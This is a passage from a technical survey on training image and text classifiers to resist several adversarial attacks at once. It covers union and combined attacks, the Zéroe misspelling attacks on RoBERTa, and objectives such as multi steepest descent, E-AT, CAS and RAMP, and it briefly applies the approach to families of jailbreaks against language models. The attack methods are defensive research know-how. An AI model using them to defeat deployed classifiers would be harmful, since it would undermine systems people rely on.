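These add up to exactly 1 for any classifier, so the average accuracy against the two particular attacks is 1/2. It can be no higher against the worst attacks within the same limits. A classifier that always answers +1 also averages 1/2. Tramèr and Boneh call two types of change mutually exclusive when no classifier can have a lower average risk against them than a constant classifier like this. The union risk is then also at least 1/2.

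Two attackers that are impossible to resist together at some limits may be manageable at others. For the same task, Tramèr and Boneh also describe a classifier with a union risk of about 35% when the ℓ∞ limit is a quarter lower, at 1.5η, even though the ℓ1 limit rises from 2 to 3.

A similar theorem holds for ℓ∞ noise and rotation. The features form a grid, and a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Moving the weak features makes no difference, because they all follow the same distribution. A classifier can resist the rotation by ignoring all N positions and using the remaining weak features, but ℓ∞ noise then defeats it. If it uses the strong feature instead, a rotation or shift can hide that feature among the weak ones. Any single classifier therefore has an average risk across the two attackers of at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion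 to 1/√N. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. If α is also 2 and there are at least 200 weak features, separate classifiers can keep the risk from each attacker below 10%. A numerical estimate puts the average risk of any single classifier in that case at 42.5% or more.

### From the toy task to real images

Real photographs don't divide neatly into one strong feature and thousands of interchangeable weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such toy distributions are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current models learn superficial patterns that share some properties of the toy features.

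Their experiments are consistent with this hypothesis but don't prove it. Separate CIFAR-10 classifiers reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise and 66.2% against ℓ1 noise. Without a conflict, a single classifier could in principle match both and have a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, but the best one reached 61.1%. The conflict on real images is therefore much milder than in the toy task, where the average accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Researchers have not removed it since, and *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes the trade-offs between types of robustness as inherent.

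At least part of the gap seems to come from the training method. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 photograph leaves black pixels at its edges. A simple program could send images with these pixels to a classifier trained against rotation and the rest to one trained against noise. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would achieve the best possible average accuracy against the two attackers. Their jointly trained network could have learned to do the same, but did not. So even if two attackers conflict during training, a model that resists both may still be possible.

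### What combined attacks add

Whether a combined attack does more damage than the union depends on the types of change and on how the threat model limits them.

Suppose first that the attacker must divide one budget between ℓ∞ noise and ℓ1 noise. Against an affine classifier, this never beats using only the stronger kind, because the effect of a divided budget is a weighted average of the effects of the two full attacks. For example, if the full ℓ∞ noise lowers the classifier's total by 0.8 and the full ℓ1 noise lowers it by 0.6, half of each lowers it by 0.7. This is the convex hull result in another form, because the changes available to this attacker are exactly those in the hull of the two balls. Tramèr and Boneh extend it to any model that is affine within the two balls around each input.

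The argument fails for rotation because the damage from a rotation does not shrink in proportion to its size. For example, suppose an affine classifier gives an image a total that is 1.1 above the threshold. Full-strength noise lowers the total by 1, and so does the most damaging spatial change, so neither attacker succeeds alone. But that spatial change only swaps the strong feature with a neighbour, which uses 2 of the 49 positions in the budget. A combined attacker can make the swap and use the remaining 47/49 of its budget for noise. This lowers the total by about 1.96, so the classifier fails.

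Non-linear classifiers can be vulnerable even to combinations of noise. The classifier with a union risk of about 35% in the toy task uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits what an ℓ1 attacker can gain by changing that feature. A combined attacker can set the strong feature to zero with a third of the ℓ1 budget and move the centre of every weak feature to zero with two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget. The altered input then contains no information about its label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

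Tramèr and Boneh tested divided-budget attacks on networks they had trained on the worst attack for each image. To combine noise with rotation, their attack draws random rotations and shifts from a reduced range, uses the remaining budget to add noise to each, and keeps the most damaging result. To combine the two kinds of noise, it alternates between updating one and updating the other.

| Images | Attackers | Accuracy against the union | Accuracy against the combination |
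|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Combining noise with rotation lowered accuracy on photographs by about 10 points, less than half the drop on handwritten digits. Tramèr and Boneh think the last row agrees with the theory, since combining the two kinds of noise made little difference. The three-point drop is still about 31 of the 1,000 test images, so the affine approximation is good but not exact. Someone who has tested each kind of noise separately gains little from testing them together, but may miss a fifth of the failures by not testing noise combined with rotation.

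### Several changes at full strength

In practice, an attacker may not have to divide a budget between attacks. Someone who uploads a photograph can change its colours, rotate it and add noise, all at full strength. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, studied this case with six kinds of change: any shift in hue, rotations of up to 10 degrees, moderate changes in saturation, brightness and contrast, and ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This threat model is wider than the union of the separate attacks, so accuracy against it should be lower.

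The changes act one after another, and their order affects the result. Their attack therefore searches for an order as well as for the size of each change:

1. Start with some order of the six changes.
2. Apply them in that order, adjusting each one with ten gradient steps to raise the loss, and stop as soon as the classifier fails.
3. If it has not failed, create a blended image in which every kind of change contributes at every position in the sequence, according to a table of weights.
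4. Use the gradient of the loss on the blended image to update the weights, read off the best order and try again, up to five times.

The order of the attacks mattered most for models that had not trained on combined attacks. When the hue change came before the noise, an ImageNet classifier trained only against ℓ∞ noise failed on 72.3% of the images it had first classified correctly, compared with 64.6% when the hue change came after. For a classifier trained on combined attacks, the figures were 60.9% and 60.8%.

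Hsiung and colleagues trained that second classifier with what they call generalised adversarial training, which uses the combined attack in the inner maximisation of the usual min-max problem. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 51.0% against hue changes alone and 38.9% against all five colour and rotation changes together. Adding noise as a sixth change lowered accuracy to 11.8%, compared with 25.2% against noise alone.

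Hsiung and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that the combination is stronger than the union. Their ImageNet figures don't settle the question because they include no union score. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained on combined attacks failed on 43.2% of images under noise alone, 5.8% under rotation, and between 1.6% and 3.3% under each of the other four changes. These rates add up to 58.1%, the most their union could reach. The combined attack succeeded on 73.5%, so at least 15% of images failed under the combination but not under any single change.

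Mild changes can add up in the same way. For the CIFAR-10 classifier trained only against noise, the separate success rates of the five colour and rotation changes summed to 51.3%, but all five combined succeeded on 75.5% of images.

The CIFAR-10 classifier with the 73.5% failure rate had an accuracy of 21.8% against all six changes. That is far better than the noise-trained classifier's 3.7%, but the classifier still misclassified most images, so Hsiung and colleagues are generous in describing their trained models as robust to any combination of the attacks. It was also less accurate than the noise-trained classifier against noise alone (46.6% compared with 53.5%) and more accurate against hue changes (80.6% compared with 70.8%), so here too the developer had to give up some resistance to noise to gain resistance to something else.

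An evaluator who runs combined attacks in random order will overestimate robustness. Against that same classifier, a random order left 32.3% accuracy, over ten points more than the searched order. Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading models from RobustBench and found that the ranking under a standard ℓ∞ test correlated only weakly with the ranking under combined attacks, so a model chosen by the standard test may not be the best choice against combined attacks.

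### Clusters of attacks on text

Text has no simple geometry that shows which attackers overlap, so a developer has to find out by experiment. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) did this for ways of misspelling text that people can still mostly read. Their benchmark, Zéroe, includes shuffling the letters of a word, inserting punctuation marks between them, deleting vowels, cutting off the last letter, keyboard typos, natural typos collected from Wikipedia edits, phonetic respellings, and replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. Depending on the attack level, the program tries to alter 20%, 50% or 80% of the words.

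They tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on three tasks. In one, the model labels each word with its part of speech. For this task they trained a model against each attack separately and tested it against all the others, measuring gains and losses in points relative to the score on clean text. They found three clusters:

- attacks that insert, delete or replace letters, which include both kinds of typo, missing vowels, cut-off endings, inserted punctuation and look-alike symbols
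- attacks that shuffle letters, either throughout the word or only between the first and last letter
- phonetic respelling, on its own

Protection within a cluster was often one-sided. Training on natural typos improved the score under heavy inserted punctuation by 29.6 points, but training on inserted punctuation improved the score under heavy natural typos by only 2.3. Training on full shuffles improved the score under heavy inner shuffles by 3.8 points, while training on inner shuffles never changed the score under full shuffles by more than half a point. The relationship between the two shuffles resembles containment, because a full shuffle sometimes leaves the first and last letters in place, as an inner shuffle always does.

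The clusters are also rather loose. Training on missing vowels raised the score under heavy inner shuffles by 5.3 points, more than training on full shuffles did. Some attacks from different clusters conflicted. Training on full shuffles lowered the score under heavy inserted punctuation by 7.7 points, and training on any other single attack lowered the score under heavy phonetic respelling, usually by one or two points.

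Eger and Benz then used leave-one-out training, in which a model trains on every attack except the one it is tested on. This simulates the situation of a developer who has collected many attacks and meets a new one. The table shows the average gain in points over a model trained only on clean text.

| Task | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all the other attacks | Trained on one other attack |
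|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 12 | 9 | 7 |

A varied collection gave more protection on average than any single substitute, but its average benefit was only a quarter of that from direct training for parts of speech, half for sentence pairs and three quarters for toxic comments. The same collection can therefore be adequate for one task and poor for another. Protection also varied by attack. Leave-one-out training barely changed the parts-of-speech score against phonetic respelling, and for toxic comments it had no overall benefit against cut-off endings.

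These attacks alter words at random, without searching for the change that would most damage a particular model, so the results show how protection carries over between fixed distributions of text. An attacker that adapts to the trained model could well find weaknesses inside a cluster that looked safe.

### Grouping attackers before training

The evidence above suggests a procedure for deciding which attackers to train against, starting with the checks that cost least.

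1. Write down what the real attacker can do, including whether it can combine methods and whether it has to divide a budget between them. For each method, choose a range of strengths. Kang and colleagues recommend a minimum so weak that a model trained against it keeps nearly its ordinary accuracy, and a maximum that substantially lowers accuracy even after training or would confuse a person. When they deliberately chose ranges of unequal strength, ℓ1 noise and elastic deformation appeared stronger than they did in the full results.

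2. Look for containment. If one attacker can do everything another can, train against the wider one and keep the narrower one for testing. For changes with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, also compare √(ε₁ε∞) with the ℓ2 limit. If it is larger, try leaving the ℓ2 attacker out of training.

3. For the remaining attackers, train one model against each and test every model against all of them. Include an ordinarily trained model for comparison, because a score of 60% against an attacker means little without knowing what it would have been otherwise. With ten attackers this takes ten training runs and 100 tests, or 110 with the ordinary model. Fine-tuning copies of an existing model costs less than training each one from scratch.

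4. Read the table in both directions. If training against A protects against B about as well as training against B does, B can leave the training set, but the reverse may not hold. In Zéroe, natural typos would be a better representative than inserted punctuation, although a gain of 29.6 points is still less than half the 62.8 that direct training on inserted punctuation achieved. A developer who needs good protection against both would keep both.

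5. Mark the pairs in which training against one attacker lowers accuracy against the other. Both must stay in the training set, since neither can stand in for the other. Repeat the comparison at lower strengths to see whether the conflict persists throughout the range that matters.

6. Train a trial model against the chosen representatives and test it on the attackers left out. Compare each result with that of the model trained directly against the same attacker in step 3. If the shortfall is larger than the application can tolerate, return that attacker to the training set.

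7. Test combinations of attackers from different groups, with the budget and in the orders that the threat model allows. Start with pairs that change the input in different ways, such as noise and rotation, because two kinds of noise under a divided budget are likely to add little. If a combination succeeds on many inputs that withstand each of its parts, treat it as a separate attacker and include it in training.

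A language model developer can follow the same steps with families of jailbreaks in place of types of noise, but has to skip the geometric test in step 2. The groups are also specific to one model and one task. A table from an older model is useful for choosing which pairs to test first, but the overlaps need checking again after the architecture or training data changes.

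## Choosing the training objective

After choosing the attackers, a developer has to decide how the training loss combines them. This choice affects overall robustness and which attacker the model resists least. Most comparisons use image classifiers trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise.

### Training on the average or on the worst attack

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives that begin in the same way. For each training image, the developer runs every attack and collects the altered versions. The "average" strategy trains on all of them, while the "max" strategy trains only on the version with the highest loss. If attacker i can make any change in the set Sᵢ, the losses for an image x with label y are

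$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The average strategy therefore aims at the risk from an equally weighted mixture, and the max strategy at the risk from the union.

Suppose three attacks on one image produce losses of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1. The average strategy uses a loss of 1.33, and all three versions influence the update. The max strategy uses only the version with a loss of 2.0 and leaves out the one at 1.9, even though that attack probably fools the model as well. This is one argument for averaging, since the developer has already run all three attacks and it is hard to tell which is worst when their losses are close.

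The argument for the max strategy rests on Danskin's theorem. To reduce a worst-case loss, it is enough to find the worst alteration and then update the model as if that alteration were fixed. Maini and colleagues point out that the theorem strictly applies only if the search has found the true worst alteration, which gradient attacks only approximate. If the ℓ1 search is weak, for example, the max strategy will rarely select ℓ1 examples, so the model will train on few of them.

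### Multi steepest descent

The max strategy runs a separate search for each type of noise and compares the results only at the end. Maini and colleagues replaced this with a single search, multi steepest descent, which compares the types at every step:

1. Start from the unaltered image and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Take one trial step for each type of noise. The ℓ∞ step moves every pixel value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the values with the largest gradients.
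3. If a trial step has gone beyond the limit for its type, move it back to the nearest permitted point.
4. Keep whichever trial step gives the highest loss, and repeat from there for a set number of steps.
5. Train the model on the final image.

The search can switch between types of noise, but step 3 ensures that the final image satisfies at least one of the limits. The search is therefore over the union, not the larger set of images that a combined attack allows.

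Maini and colleagues compared the three objectives with models trained against a single type of noise. For MNIST they used a small convolutional network with limits of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2.0 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test digits, under attacks with and without gradients.

| Training on MNIST | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
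| ℓ2 only | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Max | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Multi steepest descent | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

The average-trained and max-trained models have almost the same mean accuracy over the three types of noise, 54.8% and 55.2%, but their union accuracies differ by seven points because the average-trained model is weak against ℓ1. Compared with average training, multi steepest descent was only 2.5 points less accurate against ℓ∞ and nearly 26 points more accurate against ℓ1.

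For CIFAR-10, they used a PreAct ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
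| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Here the order of the two simpler objectives reverses. The max-trained model is now the weak one against ℓ1, and its union accuracy is 5.7 points below the average-trained model's. Multi steepest descent again has the highest union accuracy. This is only one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so nearly every photograph misclassified under ℓ2 or ℓ1 noise was also misclassified under ℓ∞ noise.

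The simpler objectives were also hard to tune. Maini and colleagues tried many training settings for each method on MNIST. Only 10% of the settings for the max strategy gave a union accuracy above 40%, and average training was even more sensitive to the settings, whereas about 40% of those for multi steepest descent gave more than 50%. To get reasonable results, they had to raise the ℓ1 limit during training from 10 to 12 for average training and restart the ℓ1 search more often for the max strategy. With multi steepest descent, they could correct a bias towards one type of noise by changing the relative sizes of the trial steps, but this didn't help the other two methods. Gradient masking caused much of the trouble, since nearly all the models had over 50% accuracy until the team added a gradient-free attack.

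### One attacker per batch

All three methods need several attacks, or several trial steps, for every image. Using one type of noise for each batch of training images takes less compute. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks the type at random. Croce and Hein introduced extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. It uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise and relies on the geometry described in the previous section to cover ℓ2.

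When E-AT fine-tunes an existing model, it gives more batches to the attacker that currently succeeds more often. The probability of choosing ℓ1 for the next batch is

$$P(\ell_1)=\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_\infty}$$

where e₁ and e∞ are the model's recent error rates on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training batches. If the model fails on 60% of images under ℓ1 noise and 40% under ℓ∞ noise, 60% of the next batches will use ℓ1. The error rates come from batches that the model has already trained on, so the rule needs no extra attacks. For full training from scratch, Croce and Hein found that simple alternation or an even random choice already worked well.

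One epoch (a pass through the training images) of fine-tuning a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 151 seconds with ℓ∞ noise alone, 160 with E-AT and 161 with SAT. The max and average strategies took 466 and 479 seconds. Multi steepest descent took only 306 because its trial steps share one gradient computation.

The next table shows the accuracy of the same network after full training with each method, with noise limits of 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The first row shows the accuracy of separate models, each trained only against the type of noise it is tested on.

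| Training on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Mean of the three | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | 48.1% | 68.7% | 59.5% | 58.8% | none |
| SAT | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| Average | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| Max | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| Multi steepest descent | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 53.4% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 42.4% |

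Someone who chose the model with the best mean would pick SAT or E-AT, but the max strategy and multi steepest descent have the best union accuracy and the lowest means. The means differ by less than a point, while union accuracy differs by up to four points.

The max strategy and multi steepest descent perform about equally well here, although Maini and colleagues found a 12-point gap with the same architecture and almost the same limits. Croce and Hein used different attacks, and Maini and colleagues had found that the max strategy was sensitive to the strength of the training attacks. So much of the earlier gap probably came from tuning, and multi steepest descent's more dependable advantage over the max strategy is that it takes about two thirds as long. The max strategy also beat average training again in this test, by four points. Tramèr and Boneh had found a smaller advantage against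 ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise, with union accuracies of 61.1% for the max strategy and 59.4% for average training. The reversal on CIFAR-10 therefore looks like an exception, but it shows that developers can't assume the worst-case objective will give higher worst-case accuracy.

Comparisons of training time also depend on the number of attack steps. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, found that training against several types of attack could take up to ten times as long as efficient training against one, partly because the original version of multi steepest descent used 50 steps per image. With five steps, it took about as long as ordinary adversarial training but had no better union accuracy. They proposed adding random noise to the images and learning how much each pixel should receive, while still training only against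 ℓ∞ attacks. This raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 to 20 points, from a starting level of about 15% to 20%, and added roughly 10% to training time. Accuracy remained below the 47% reached with the 50-step method.

For a large network, fine-tuning may be the only practical option. Croce and Hein used E-AT to fine-tune a WideResNet-70-16 that another team had trained against ℓ∞ noise. Three epochs raised its accuracy against ℓ1 noise from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. But its accuracy against ℓ∞ noise, the only kind it had originally resisted well, fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

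### Choosing attackers with a bandit algorithm

With twenty attackers, averaging over all of them on every image becomes very slow. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* presents Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, or CAS, which picks one attacker per batch according to how useful it has recently been. A bandit problem is named after slot machines: a gambler has to find out which machines pay best while still playing them. In CAS each attacker is a machine, and the payout is an improvement in robustness. Before each batch, CAS does the following:

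1. For each attacker, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the model's recent losses against that attacker. The faster the losses are falling, the higher the reward. The logarithm stops attackers with large losses from dominating.
2. It adds a share of any change in the losses against other attackers. Suppose the loss against fog fell from 2.0 to 1.8 between two fog batches, and one of the four batches in between used blur. Blur then gets a quarter of the logarithm of 2.0/1.8, or 0.026, multiplied by the weight of fog. If the loss had risen, blur would lose reward.
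3. It turns the total reward R into a score, with a bonus for attackers it has seldom used.
4. It draws the next attacker at random, with a probability proportional to its score times its weight.

If CAS has used attacker v for Nᵥ of N batches, the score is

$$e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$

where α controls how strongly CAS favours attackers with high rewards.

The reason for switching so often is that long runs against one attacker damage the rest. When the team fine-tuned a model on one attacker after another, for three epochs each, the gains and losses in robust accuracy over all pairs of attackers added up to a negative total. They explain this with an approximate bound. Suppose fine-tuning against one attacker moves the model's parameters a distance d. The resulting change in the average risk is at most about

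$$-\,g\,d\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda d^2$$

Here g is the steepness of the average risk, λ is its largest curvature, and ψ is the angle between the direction that most improves the average and the direction that most improves resistance to the current attacker. The bound is negative only when the distance d is less than 2g cos ψ/λ. With a steepness of 1, an angle of 60 degrees and a curvature of 10, d must be below 0.1. A move shorter than that improves the average, but a longer one may make it worse. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, the bound doesn't guarantee improvement at any distance.

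The team fine-tuned a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against 21 attackers: the usual three types of noise, with limits of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, and 18 "semantic" attacks, such as fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. Each type of noise was weighted 6 and each semantic attack 1, so the two groups counted equally. CAS had a weighted average accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 51.5% for average training, 51.5% for E-AT and 51.4% for a random choice of attacker. These differences are small, since the spread between runs was about 0.35 points. PCGrad, which runs every attack and removes the conflicting parts of the updates, did slightly better at 52.1%. CAS was much faster than average training, taking an average of 2,408 seconds over three data sets compared with 47,241. Choosing an attacker at random took 2,387 seconds, so nearly all of the speedup comes from using one attacker per batch.

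The main results give the weighted average and the mean for each group, but not the union accuracy or the accuracy against individual attackers. Each semantic attack has a weight of 1/36, so if the model's accuracy against one of them fell from 50% to zero, the overall score would fall by only 1.4 points. A ten-point drop against one semantic attack would lower it by 0.28 points, about the margin between CAS and E-AT. With a mixture risk of 48.2%, the earlier bound exceeds 100% for each of the 21 attackers, so the average can't rule out that any given attacker always succeeds. The mean of 52.9% for the three types of noise could also hide quite unequal results, as such averages did for the public models in *Auto-ART*.

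The reward adds to this concern because it measures recent progress, so an attacker that always succeeds and shows no sign of weakening receives no reward for its own results. The bonus ensures that CAS keeps trying such an attacker, but CAS's rule, unlike E-AT's, doesn't prioritize the attacker that does the most damage. CAS is reasonable when the goal is a weighted average over many attackers, but it needs separate tests against each attacker before anyone relies on it to resist them individually.

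### What joint training costs

To measure how much joint training reduces accuracy, a developer can compare the joint model's accuracy against each attacker with that of a model trained only against that attacker. Tramèr and Boneh found that joint training usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error. The loss can vary widely between attackers. On MNIST, their separately trained models were 91.4% accurate against ℓ∞ noise and 94.6% accurate against rotations and shifts. Their joint model lost less than two points against the noise but nine against the rotations and shifts.

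Maini and colleagues got more extreme results on MNIST. Multi steepest descent was within about one point of the separate model against ℓ2 noise and five points below it against ℓ1, but nearly 28 points below it against ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, it was less than three points below the separate model against ℓ∞ and better than the separate model against ℓ2. It was also 45 points better against ℓ1, but only because the ℓ1-only model had failed. That model resisted the gradient attack used in training but not attacks that don't use gradients. A separate model is therefore a fair benchmark only if its training has worked.

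In Croce and Hein's tests, the max strategy lost between two and three points of accuracy against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise and 10.9 against ℓ1. E-AT spread the loss more evenly, losing 5.1 points against ℓ∞, 2.3 against ℓ2 and 6.5 against ℓ1. The best method reached a union accuracy of 44.0%, which could have been as high as 48.1%, the lowest of the three separate accuracies, if joint training had not reduced accuracy.

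In return, joint training gives some protection against attackers outside the training set. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks (WideResNet-28-10) against eight attacks that none of them had trained on, including patches, picture frames, fog and elastic deformation. The best network trained against a single type of noise withstood all eight on 8.6% of images. Average training raised this to 10.9%, the max strategy to 15.3% and E-AT to 15.9%. These figures are very low, so joint training does not replace training against an attacker that the developer already knows about.

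### Adding an attacker without losing the previous one

Fine-tuning against a new attacker can quickly undo resistance to the old one. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, saw this after a single epoch, when a model trained against ℓ∞ noise lost much of its resistance to it while learning to resist ℓ1. Their method tries to preserve that resistance by linking the model's answers to the two attacks:

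1. Choose the two attackers whose balls have the largest volumes. With limits of 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1.
2. Run both attacks on each image, and compute the loss on whichever version is worse, as in the max strategy.
3. Find the images that the model still classifies correctly under the old attack.
4. For those images, add a penalty that grows with the difference between the model's predicted probabilities for the two altered versions.

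The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{max}}+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

where L_KL is the penalty, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and λ sets its strength. If the model recognises a cat under ℓ∞ noise but sees a dog under ℓ1 noise, the penalty pushes the second answer towards the first. When training from scratch, Jiang and Singh also run ordinary training on unaltered images alongside the adversarial training. In each layer they keep only the part of the ordinary update that points the same way as the adversarial one, and then average the two.

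With a PreAct ResNet-18 trained from scratch, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for the max strategy, but repeated runs varied by about as much. With a weaker penalty, RAMP matched the max strategy at 44.0% and was more accurate on unaltered images (82.1% compared with 80.4%), which may be the more useful result.

The gains over E-AT in fine-tuning were clearer. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-70-16 reached a union accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for E-AT. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a small vision transformer reached 29.1%, compared with 23.4%. Its accuracy against ℓ1, the most damaging attacker, was about six points higher than with E-AT, but it was 2.4 points lower against ℓ∞ and 1.6 lower against ℓ2, so E-AT would have been better for anyone mainly concerned with ℓ∞ noise.

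Jiang and Singh also changed the limits, and their results revealed a weakness in leaving an attacker out of training. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 instead of 0.5, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with E-AT had an accuracy of 41.0% against ℓ∞ and 52.9% against ℓ1, much like the other methods. Against ℓ2, which it had never trained on, its accuracy was only 25.5%, compared with 35.7% for the max strategy and 37.2% for RAMP. A developer could have foreseen this using the geometric rule, because an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ1 limit of 12 cover ℓ2 noise only up to about 0.62. Under RAMP's rule, the pair to train on was ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in this case.

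*S2O* (2026) adds a term to the loss that discourages strong correlations between the network's weights. Computing the correlations directly takes a lot of computation, so the method estimates them from the outputs of the last layer. Combined with RAMP, *S2O* raised union accuracy from 37.1% to 37.5% with the wider ℓ2 limit. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9%. Improvements this small are hard to tell apart from the variation between training runs. In ordinary adversarial training, the extra term made each epoch about 20% longer.

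*Robust CurveMoE* reports larger gains from changing the network as well as the training. The network contains several specialised sub-networks and a router that decides how to use them for each image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, its union accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for multi steepest descent, so at least one of the three attackers still succeeded on more than four fifths of the images. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, the figures were 39.7% and 35.8%.

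### Comparing published union scores

Union accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the limits, the data and the network match. The table collects several of the results above, with two for ImageNet. It gives the limits in the order ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1.

| Method | Data | Network | Limits | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi steepest descent (Maini and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | 47.0% |
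| Multi steepest descent (Croce and Hein) | CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 43.9% |
| RAMP | CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 44.6% |
| RAMP, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 with extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 53.3% |
| RAMP with S2O | CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 59.9% |
| RAMP with S2O | CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 37.5% |
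| Learned noise (Patil and colleagues) | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2/255, 2, 72 | 32% |
| RAMP, fine-tuned | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255, 2, 255 | 20.9% |

RAMP with S2O has the highest score on CIFAR-10, 59.9%, but it was tested with only a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ limit. The same method scored 37.5% with a wider ℓ2 limit. On ImageNet, Patil and colleagues' method appears to be 11 points better than RAMP with the same architecture, but it was tested with half the ℓ∞ limit and less than a third of the ℓ1 limit. Neither the 59.9% nor the 11-point lead shows which method would be more robust under equal conditions.

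The definition of the score is also worth checking. *Generalist++* (2025) reports union robustness but defines it as the average of the accuracies against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. If those accuracies were 50% and 70%, this score would be 60%, although the true union accuracy could be no higher than 50%.

### Training for a range of attack strengths

A single type of attack can also come in several strengths. The largest limit on strength allows every change that the smaller limits allow, so the max strategy then amounts to training at the largest limit. This lowers accuracy on weakly altered and unaltered images, which most systems receive far more often than strongly altered ones.

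In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) compared training at the largest noise limit with training at limits drawn uniformly at random, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ noise. They also trained a separate model for each limit and a network of their own design that adjusts to the expected noise strength.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Mean |
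|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 69.8% |
| At random limits | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% | 71.2% |
| Best separate model for each column | 95.1% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 74.0% |
| Threat Conditional Network | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 74.7% |

Training at random limits raised mean accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered accuracy against the strongest attack by nearly four points. A developer who looked only at the mean would miss that drop.

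The Threat Conditional Network avoided that loss. It is a single network with an add-on that increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. The add-on takes the expected attack strength as input and rescales the network's internal signals accordingly, so the same weights can behave like a model for weak attacks or one for strong attacks. During training, the attack strength varies at random, and unaltered images appear more often than any single attack strength.

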